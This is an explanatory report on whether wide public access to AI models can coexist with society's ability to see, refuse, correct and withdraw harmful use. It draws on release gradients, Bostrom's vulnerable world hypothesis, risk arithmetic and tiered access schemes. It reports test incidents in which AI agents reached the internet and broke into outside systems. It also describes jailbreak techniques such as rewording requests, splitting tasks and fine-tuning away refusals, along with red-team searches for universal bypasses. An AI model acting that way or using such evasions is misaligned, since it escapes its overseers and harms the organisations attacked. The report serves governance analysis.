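# Whether wide access to AI can be separated from loss of control

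## What access and control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the rules, institutions and technical measures that determine who may build and use AI systems, and what happens when those systems do harm. Much of the debate is about whether AI must become harder to govern as the capability spreads. Many people think it must, and that a society therefore has to either leave AI with a few firms or give it to everybody and accept that nobody is in charge. Others suspect that this trade-off comes from the way companies currently build and distribute AI, and that a different design would reduce it. It is hard to tell who is right while "access" and "control" each have several meanings.

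### Models and how developers release them

This report is about general-purpose AI models, which can write prose, produce computer code or work through a problem in mathematics. These models learn from examples instead of following a list of rules written by a developer. The developer builds a network of simple processing units, feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and uses an algorithm to adjust the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, when the network gets something wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are stored in a file that costs little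 to copy.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its weights, the numbers set during training, to turn an input into an output. This requires access to the weights and enough computing power, though a single run needs only a tiny fraction of what training needed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples, which changes the weights. A developer might fine-tune a model on X-ray images so that it reads scans better. The same technique can undo the earlier training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

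A model is also only one part of the product people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models, a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the weights, so someone who obtains only the weights gets the model without the filters.

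Developers choose how much of this to hand over. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the choice as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, which the following table condenses.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | Example |
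|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing directly; the model is for the developer's own use | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Type requests into one product | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| A programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| A programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, without receiving the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) |
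| The weights, training data and code | Also study how the developer made the model | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The sharpest break on this scale comes when the weights leave the developer's control. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and people use it over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and code, and some have restrictive licences.

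Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues explain that a website can take down a model it distributes, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody else has saved. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a fault for every user at once, as the operator of a hosted model can. The developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

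### Four kinds of wide access

Wide access may mean that many people can use a model, that many can adapt it, that many possess it, or that many have a say in its rules. People often group these together in political arguments, but in practice some can exist without the others.

Use means being able to get a model to do work. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people with little education who draft a formal complaint with ChatGPT, which they do without holding or changing the model. Adapting means changing the model to fit one's own work. A law firm can do this by fine-tuning a hosted model on its own contracts, and the altered weights can stay on the operator's machines.

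Possession means holding a copy of a model that one can inspect, duplicate and change. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to help contain a break-in on its servers in July 2026. A security team with its own copy of a model can feed it anything found while investigating a break-in, without another company's permission.

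Having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to run it, however. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, because a person who has downloaded the weights still needs the skill and computing infrastructure to run them. For somebody with an old laptop, a large open-weight model may be less accessible than a hosted one with a free tier. Letting people use a model without giving them its weights is called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this as controlled interfaces that let a developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

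Having a say in the rules is another matter. Suppose a public vote gives a licence for a drug-discovery model to only a handful of laboratories, because the same model could help someone design a poison. Few people would then use the model, but everyone would have had a part in that decision. Seger and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which the laboratories work under restrictions and the medicines go to anyone who needs them. They distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI" (use, development, profits and governance) and point out that these can conflict, since a public that governs AI may well choose to restrict it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly reserves the word "democratic" for AI shaped by collective decision-making, and notes that "democratization" often means only making AI open and accessible.

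### Three kinds of lost control

"Loss of control" has at least three meanings. In the mildest, a developer can no longer decide who else has its model. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others case by case, to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues report that the weights were circulating on a public file-sharing network a week later. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control deliberately. Theft would also end it, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

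In AI safety research, "loss of control" usually means something more alarming. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. In July 2026, both OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that AI agents (models set up to act on their own) had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Limiting who may use a model does not by itself prevent such incidents. One of the OpenAI models was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release, so it had no public users to restrict.

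These incidents fell well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition because people regained control. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The power to take such steps matters for the remaining meaning of "loss of control", which is about society rather than the developer or the machine.

A society that governs the use of AI needs four governing powers: the ability to see harmful use, refuse it, correct the system, and withdraw it. Seeing might mean software that flags suspicious conversations for a person to read. Refusing covers both the training that makes a model turn down a request and the filter that catches what the training missed. Correcting means changing the system after someone finds a fault, and withdrawing means cutting off a user or shutting the model down. In this report, "loss of control" means that nobody who answers to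 society's rules can do these things any longer. People who warn that spreading AI will make it ungovernable have this loss in mind.

Society can lose control over how AI is used even when the developer's weights are secure and its model is obedient. A company might achieve both while keeping no records and answering every request. Society then could not see or refuse harmful use unless it could compel the company to change its practices. This dependence on a company also explains why some people distrust the whole arrangement. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a firm that controls access can begin to regard itself as the technology's governor.

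### Who develops, who serves, who directs

If control can stay in place while use spreads, something must remain concentrated. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a 2024 post by Matthew Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three things that can be. Development is concentrated when a few organisations make the leading models, and service provision is concentrated when a few companies host them. Concentration of control, in Barnett's usage, depends on who directs the systems and sets their tasks. At one extreme a single government directs every major AI system, and at the other billions of users each decide what the AI they rent will do.

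Barnett argues that development, hosting and control can vary independently. A few developers could license their models to many independent hosts, or a few hosts could leave their customers free to fine-tune and direct the models. In October 2024 he saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that hosting was consolidating, while control looked more diffuse. He thought diffuse control lowered the risk that AI systems would act together against human interests, because systems that take orders from many different people are less likely to unite behind one goal.

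A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* was not convinced, and argued that development, hosting and control form a chain of dependence. If either development or hosting is in few hands, those few can cut everyone else off, and the commenter expected them to do so during a rapid advance in AI. If both are in many hands, control will be too, because the commenter saw nothing that would stop a person with the hardware and software from directing the AI.

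Barnett answered with two comparisons. Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out if there is a dispute, but it depends on its customers' money, so it gives them wide discretion over what they run. A bank hosts its customers' accounts, but law and contract prevent it from treating the money as its own. Barnett conceded that control might prove less dispersed than it had seemed, for instance if a government nationalised the AI companies. He thought this would show that people had misjudged who was in control, not that the categories were faulty.

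The reader is right that a host keeps the technical ability to cut people off, even though revenue and contracts give it reasons not to, including legal reasons in the bank's case. Barnett's categories still hold, because a user can direct an AI system from day to day while somebody else keeps the means of stopping it. This combination is the interesting one for governing AI, because the ability that the reader fears is the same one that a society needs when it wants to withdraw a dangerous system. Bank accounts already work this way, since the holder decides what to spend but a court can order the bank to freeze the account.

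The other half of the objection is harder to answer. A person who has the hardware and software seems to have everything needed to direct an AI system and keep others from interfering. If that is always true, giving more people the hardware and software also gives them control of the system.

### A chatbot, a download and a library

Wide use of an AI system does not by itself remove control over it. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, but using a hosted chatbot gives people neither a copy of the weights nor a vote on the rules. The operator still holds all four governing powers: it can scan conversations, block requests, send a fix to everyone and close accounts. These powers are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues describe users who get past a refusal by rewording the request, or by splitting a harmful task into steps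 that look innocent one at a time, and they note that some misuse is difficult to detect. But an operator that discovers such a trick can act against it for every user.

Suppose one person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home on a computer with no network connection. By headcount, this is about as narrow as access gets. But nobody else sees the requests, fine-tuning can remove the refusals, a corrected version arrives only if the owner installs it, and no one can recall the copy. This is true whether or not the owner means any harm. A doctor might choose the same set-up to keep patients' records off other companies' servers. In the two cases compared here, whether the governing powers exist depends far more on where the weights are than on how many people use the model.

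A lending library is a less clear case. Borrowers possess the book for the length of the loan. The library can refuse a loan or recall a book, but it cannot see what a borrower does with the contents or correct a misprint while the book is on loan. It keeps some of the four powers and loses others, so giving someone possession does not have to end all four.

A library's recall works because copying a four-hundred-page book is tedious. If the library lent out model weights, the borrower could return the file on the due date and keep a perfect copy, so the recall would achieve nothing. Holding a thing and being able to copy it are separate abilities, though anyone who holds an ordinary computer file can also copy it. If a design let people hold a working model on their own premises without being able to copy or alter it, their position would be closer to that of the library's borrower than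 to that of someone who has downloaded the model.

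## The argument that wide access must cost control

People who expect AI to become ungovernable as it spreads often start from the premise that the more people any technology enables to do great damage, the more likely it is that one of them will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

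Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have found it too. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Most people would never have used the method, but Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

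The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns. They also cannot reliably solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

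Bostrom leaves open the possibility of control even after everybody has a dangerous capability, but it would have to shift from the tool to the people. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. This would cost around $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. For biology, Bostrom suggests a much milder measure. Instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order. Their customers could use the machine without possessing it, much like the users of a hosted AI model. The hypothesis is therefore a warning about destructive ability that nobody oversees, and it does not establish that wide use of AI must create such ability.

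Tristan Harris, a technologist who had earlier warned about social media, raised a similar worry about AI in a TED talk. Harris (2025) draws two axes in *The Narrow Path*. Along the "Let It Rip" axis, AI's power spreads to every business, laboratory, country and teenager, which probably leads to chaos, with floods of fakes, more fraud, easier attacks on infrastructure and dangerous new uses of biology. Along the "Lock It Down" axis, a few trusted companies or states keep the power, which probably leads to dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth and pervasive surveillance. Harris wants a narrow path between the two, where power comes with responsibility at every level.

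However, "Let It Rip" combines several policies. Harris describes it as open-sourcing AI, deregulating it and accelerating its spread, and a country could do one of these without the others. The chaos that results from "Let It Rip" might come from letting people download the models or from the lack of rules, rather than from the number of users. A country could, for example, give every teenager free use of a hosted model under strict rules. Anyone who thinks that wide access itself causes loss of control needs a further argument to rule out arrangements like this.

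### What "must" could mean

Harris objects to people who call the present course of AI inevitable. He asks whether the laws of physics would bring it about even if nobody on Earth wanted it. He prefers to call a better course difficult, and cites the treaties on nuclear testing and the ozone layer as difficult things that countries have done. But there are different kinds of difficulty, and someone who says wide access must mean losing control could be referring to any of them.

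A link between access and control is logically necessary if breaking it would be a contradiction. Nobody can publish a secret and still keep it secret, for example. The link is computationally necessary if no machine or procedure could break it with a feasible amount of computing. Economic necessity is weaker. People could break the link, but it would cost more than anyone would pay, or rivals who left it in place would undercut them. The link is politically necessary if breaking it is affordable but requires the agreement of people who will not give it.

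One coherent counterexample refutes a claim of logical necessity, and one working machine refutes a claim of computational necessity. Whether a claim of economic or political necessity is true depends more on when it is made, because prices fall and a government that rejected a treaty may sign it after an election or a disaster.

### Seven premises

An argument that wide access must lead to loss of control has to rule out every arrangement that would provide both access and control. The seven premises below would do this if they were all true. For each premise, the table gives the kind of necessity claimed and the kind of arrangement that might counter it.

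| | Premise | Necessity claimed | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access hands over the means to copy and alter a model | Logical | Use over a network, without the weights |
| 2 | Whoever owns a machine can read and change what it runs | Computational | Hardware sealed against its owner |
| 3 | Nobody can govern use that nobody can watch | Logical | Proof of compliance that hides the content |
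| 4 | Anyone can get the computing power needed | Economic | Controls on chips |
| 5 | Nobody can hold many operators to one rule | Political | Shared rules with technical enforcement |
| 6 | What one developer withholds soon appears elsewhere | Economic | A delay long enough to prepare |
| 7 | Nobody can tell good uses from harmful ones | Computational | Checks on the user, or defences against the harm |

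The first premise is strongest for downloaded models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads easily once its weights are available. But the premise is false as a claim about all access, because people can use hosted chatbots without downloading the model. A defender of the argument could reply that hosted use is a poor substitute, because hospitals, armies and security teams want a model on their own premises. The second premise then becomes the obstacle to keeping control. A processor has to work on the model's actual weights, so anyone with physical control of the machine might read them from its memory or replace the software that enforces a rule.

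The premise about watching seems true almost by definition, since seeing harmful use is one of the four governing powers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes several ways a dangerous model can escape a regulator's notice. Its training may use too little computing power to trigger a reporting rule, its developer may be required to report but do so badly or not at all, or it may be in another country, where people can reach it with software that disguises their location. Kembery adds that publishing a model's weights makes it harder for regulators to tell who has the capability, even though it looks like a gain in transparency.

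Still, people can enforce some rules without watching anyone. A speed limiter on a lorry works when nobody is looking at the driver, and a filter can block a request without showing it to a person. But somebody has to learn that a filter failed before anyone can correct it. The premise is therefore too strong when applied to refusing harmful use, though it is more plausible for finding and fixing mistakes.

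In the usual picture of AI, which Kembery's paper calls "Big Compute", a few firms train the most capable models in huge data centres. These are expensive and hard to hide, so governments can regulate the firms and use the amount of computing as a rough sign of danger. In the contrasting "Proliferation" paradigm, five developments weaken this arrangement: models become smaller, some stay hidden from regulators, users find ways to augment old models, computing spreads across many separate machines, and developers publish weights. Kembery cites research estimating that the computing power a language model needs for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. He also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3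 would cost around $83 in 2029.

These figures are about reaching a fixed level of capability, and don't mean that anyone can afford to train the leading model of the day. Kembery also found that the decentralised networks of 2024 were tiny. One of them, Akash, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. The premise is best understood as a prediction that dangerous capabilities will become cheap some time after they first appear. How much this matters depends on whether a model several years old, perhaps with improvements, could cause a catastrophe.

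A government might instead try to bind everyone who runs a model to the same rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is developed by many independent actors, including companies, universities, states and open-source communities, that their number is growing, and that none of them can coordinate the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each additional actor able to develop leading AI makes it harder to coordinate a pause in an emergency. States also have difficulty observing small developers, which is one reason *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to govern only the most advanced models for now. Bostrom argues that if a technology is dangerous enough, a single state that refuses to adopt safeguards puts all the others at risk.

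Most of this evidence, however, is about developers, who are harder to control than companies that run somebody else's model. A developer needs nobody's permission to use the model it trained, but a company running another's model may depend on the supplier for the weights, updates and licence, and the supplier can make compliance a condition of providing them. Kembery gives the example of splitting the work of training among 256 sites, so that a government would have to act against 256 bodies in different places. This is alarming mainly if none of those bodies depends on anyone else.

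Even perfect control over one company's model would not help much if another company soon offered the same thing without conditions. Bostrom expects rediscovery to defeat secrecy in the nuclear case, and AI has a mild precedent. OpenAI initially withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) noted that anyone could now train a model of that class from scratch for about $20. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later joined Anthropic, concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. Kembery calls this conclusion "overly deterministic", because dangerous capabilities will spread without safeguards only if many developers and others make decisions that allow it.

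A delay can also be useful in itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that slowing the spread gives people time to establish safety practices before more actors reach the frontier. The paper also warns that a leaked system may keep improving after the leak, so the delay can be shorter than it first appeared. The premise should therefore give a specific length of time instead of "soon", and whether it is true may vary by capability.

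The remaining premise is that nobody can separate good uses from harmful ones. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* observes that a model that helps to design medicines may also help to design a pathogen. In computer security, a defender and an attacker may send a model the same request to find flaws in the same program, and no filter can tell from identical text which of them intends harm. Other harms do not come from any particular request. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how interdependent automated agents, for instance in financial markets, could turn small failures into a cascade even if each agent's task was legitimate.

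But many harmful requests are easy to recognise, and an operator could also consider who the user is and what they have requested before. The premise is convincing for a filter that sees one anonymous message, but much less so for a bank or a laboratory supplier that knows its customers.

### One working design and many leaks

One design is enough to refute the claim that wide access must mean losing control. It would have to let many people use a model while someone accountable under society's rules keeps the four governing powers. Hosted chatbots already come close, if their operators are accountable. But they do not show that a society can control AI, because someone refused by one service may be able to download an equally capable model.

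In practice, keeping control while giving wide access therefore requires closing every route by which people could get the dangerous capability without oversight. This means preventing theft of the weights, tampering with the hardware and secret training of an equivalent model, and detecting hidden misuse. It also means guarding against lax operators, rediscovery of the capability, and harmful requests that look legitimate. Suppose the safeguard against each of these seven threats had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all seven held would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. These numbers are invented, and some routes may be too slow or costly for anyone to use, but the example shows that a system can be unreliable even when each of its parts is fairly reliable.

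This asymmetry explains some of the disagreement. An engineer can be right that no law of computing forces a trade-off between access and control, and a security official can still be right to expect that somebody will leave a route open. Kembery fears proliferation, but suggests that policymakers might welcome free access to powerful models over a network while being cautious about publishing weights, because only network access can be reversed.

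### A billion users

The security official's worry has a mathematical form. Suppose that each of N users has the same small chance, p, of causing a disaster, and that what one user does has no effect on the others. The chance that a given user does not cause a disaster is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

This approaches certainty as N grows, however small p is. Suppose that a model has a billion users and that one in a million attempts a catastrophe, making 1,000 attempts. (Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.) The table shows what happens if safeguards stop various shares of these attempts.

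| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

With a billion users, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts make almost no difference to the chance that somebody succeeds. Keeping that chance near 1% requires safeguards that stop about 99.999% of attempts. With only a thousand users, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.1% even with no safeguards. This is the best quantitative case for restricting a dangerous capability to a few people.

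Halving the number of attackers does not help much either. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, 500 attackers would still have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Bostrom also finds little benefit, but he reasons from uncertainty about how destructive a future technology will be. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this sort of risk by only 5% or 10%.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses almost the same formula to estimate how long civilisations last. In its model, E people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which gives a median survival time of roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos put E at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he found about 180,000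 people who had written at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If new methods allowed just 10,000 people to end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years.

Published articles measure competence, and few geneticists want to end civilisation. The fear about AI is that attackers will no longer need competence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most individual attackers are disturbed and unskilled, and that they might gain most from a model that makes killing easier. A disaster doesn't require malice either. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, warned that a global village will have global village idiots, and that one could be too many. Past attacks are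 therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cautions that its own estimates, based on historical data, miss the main source of future risk: technology that could put destructive ability in many more hands.

The calculation for a billion users, however, makes the generous assumption that all 1,000 attempts could succeed if the model helps. Sotos, by contrast, counts only people who have everything they need, including the means to produce and deliver a weapon, and most people with a chatbot have no laboratory. If only ten of the 1,000 attackers could carry out the rest of the plan, safeguards that stopped 99.9% of attempts would reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 1%.

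It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent, because a billion people who use the same model rely on the same safeguards. If there is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that lets every attempt through, and the safeguards otherwise stop everything, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as in the first row of the table. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds is also 1%, instead of 99.996%. The average number of successes is still ten, because the flaw would let all 1,000 through. Shared safeguards are therefore much better than the formula implies if a single success would be fatal, but no better on average if the harms add up. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes the danger of shared safeguards as monoculture, in which a subtle flaw in a dominant model turns up everywhere.

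Sotos argues that letting P vary around its average would only shorten a civilisation's expected survival. This is right if P differs from person to person, since one person who is certain to act is enough to end it, but wrong if the uncertainty is about something everyone shares, such as a flaw in a common safeguard. Attackers can also influence one another. Bostrom expects that a first attack would draw attention to the idea and encourage others to copy it, raising the rate of attacks just when society was weakest.

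The formula counts only one attempt per attacker, but real attackers can try again. If each of the 1,000 made 100 independent attempts, safeguards that stopped 99.999% of attempts would leave a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. New attackers may also appear over time, and a 1% annual risk of disaster adds up to a 50% chance over about 69 years. But a failed attempt may expose the attacker, and an operator that closes the account after the first failure prevents the other 99 attempts.

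A single plot may also have several steps, each with its own chance of discovery. If five independent checks each stop 90% of plots, together they would stop 99.999%, so no single safeguard has to be nearly perfect. But the checks must be independent. Five filters made by the same company from the same data might all miss the same trick, whereas a filter, a bank and a supplier of laboratory equipment are less likely to all miss it.

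The formula also treats the first success as the end of civilisation. Sotos adopts this assumption openly, and ignores how near misses would affect people's behaviour. The assumption suits a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, but not most misuse of AI. Criminals commit fraud every day and society survives. For fraud, the average number of successes matters rather than the first one, so safeguards that stop 99% of attempts are very valuable. Even in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, the loss of one city does not end civilisation, and he expects the destruction of a few cities to create strong public support for drastic measures.

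Whether people can act on the lessons of a first disaster depends partly on who has the model's weights, because only the operator of a hosted model can fix the weakness that allowed it for every user at once. If a hosted model and a downloadable one each had a billion users, including the same number of dangerous people, they could pose the same risk at first and very different risks a year later.

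## Letting people use a model without holding it

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the means to copy or alter it, just as a restaurant can feed a thousand people without showing any of them the recipe. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of AI release on a similar distinction. A model's weights are information, which anyone with the file can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool, which can finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics.

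### Why partial secrecy fails

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers who worried about misuse mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. Selective disclosure works for plain facts, as when a hospital publishes how many patients it treated but keeps their names private. Practical knowledge is harder to disclose selectively, because people can use the same knowledge for good or harm. Shevlane found "no sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the beneficial uses and too little for the harmful ones.

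Microsoft's DialoGPT, a chatbot from 2019, shows how imprecise it is to withhold part of a model. Its makers worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get any text out of it. This blocked some users entirely, but others found substitute code online and had full use of the model. OpenAI's decision to release only smaller versions of GPT-2 at first was also imprecise, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. A developer also can't take information back once it has spread, as LLaMA's weights did.

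Shevlane therefore proposed two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use a system, for what, and what it will do for them. A developer can build them into the software, by training a model to refuse certain requests, for example, or into its procedures, such as by vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or making their own version without them. Neither set works well alone, because users can fine-tune published weights to remove the refusals, and people don't need to steal a model to misuse it if it answers every request.

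Keeping the weights on the operator's servers provides most of the second set automatically, because users cannot edit a file they never receive. They can still adapt the model by sending examples for fine-tuning, which the operator checks first. Shevlane suggested that outside scientists could study a model in a similar way. They would send in a program that analyses the network, and the developer would run it and return the results. Preventing reproduction is harder because a customer can train a rival model on the answers (called distillation), although limits on the number of requests slow this down.

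In 2020, OpenAI was already renting out GPT-3 over a network, which let people use the model without holding it. The remaining question is how well the controls work in practice.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer at a small firm asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in the firm's software. The operator's first control is the account, which links each request to a customer the operator can later warn or ban. Some operators ask for more than an email address. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic requires some users to show a government identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks.

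The account also determines the tier, meaning which model the programmer may use and how strict its safeguards are. Someone who steals an account gets its owner's permissions, so OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models to have a login that resists phishing.

A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for signs of misuse, then checks the request. If a classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a risky request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice. If the request gets through, Fable may still decline it because of its training, and classifiers also check Fable's output.

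Some misuse, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps, becomes visible only later. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and its sister model Mythos for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It logs each time an employee looks at this data, and it deletes nearly all of the data after the 30 days.

Finally, the operator can close the account, remove an ability from the model for everybody, or withdraw the model. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, presented this as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that hosts its model can see what people do with it and then change the terms.

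### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Mythos had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of security organisations and companies that run important infrastructure. Anthropic kept this arrangement in later versions. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

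The two names show that an operator can accept different levels of risk for different users. A hospital's software team and an anonymous teenager can use the same weights on the same servers and get different answers to the same question. An operator cannot control access this way when users can download the weights.

OpenAI has a similar system for security work. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. For example, the default version refuses to write a working attack on a flaw that is already public, and offers defensive help instead. For a verified defender, GPT‑5.5 writes the attack so the defender can check that a repair works. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber will try the attack on a live target. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT‑5.5.

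| Offer | Who can use it | Security work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Finding flaws, but not writing attacks that exploit them |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting | Advanced security work |
| GPT‑5.5 | Anyone | General programming, with standard safeguards |
| GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, checking repairs, sorting flaws by urgency |
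| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | A limited group that protects critical infrastructure | Authorised test attacks |

OpenAI has since replaced its most permissive model twice. In August 2026, it revealed GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and divided its programme for defenders into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). GPT‑6 Cyber followed in November, trained to stay within the limits a security researcher sets. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first.

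### How well the safeguards hold

A bypass of a model's safeguards, or "jailbreak", can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal bypasses, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal bypass in brief testing. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. It aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker before the bypasses are widely used.

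Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, covers a further round of tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. None produced evidence of a bypass at the highest level of severity. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, according to the accompanying technical report, every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations ran on the fallback model, the older one that takes over when a classifier intervenes. If so, these attacks succeeded without reaching the capability that the classifiers exist to protect.

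These results are encouraging, but they cannot establish the very high reliability that a catastrophic capability would require. A thousand hours of failed attempts is weak evidence about what a million hostile users would find in a year. The tests also focus on cyberattacks, where society can usually survive a failure and learn from it.

### What the safeguards cost

Strict safeguards also stop legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards then usually gets answers only to the harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

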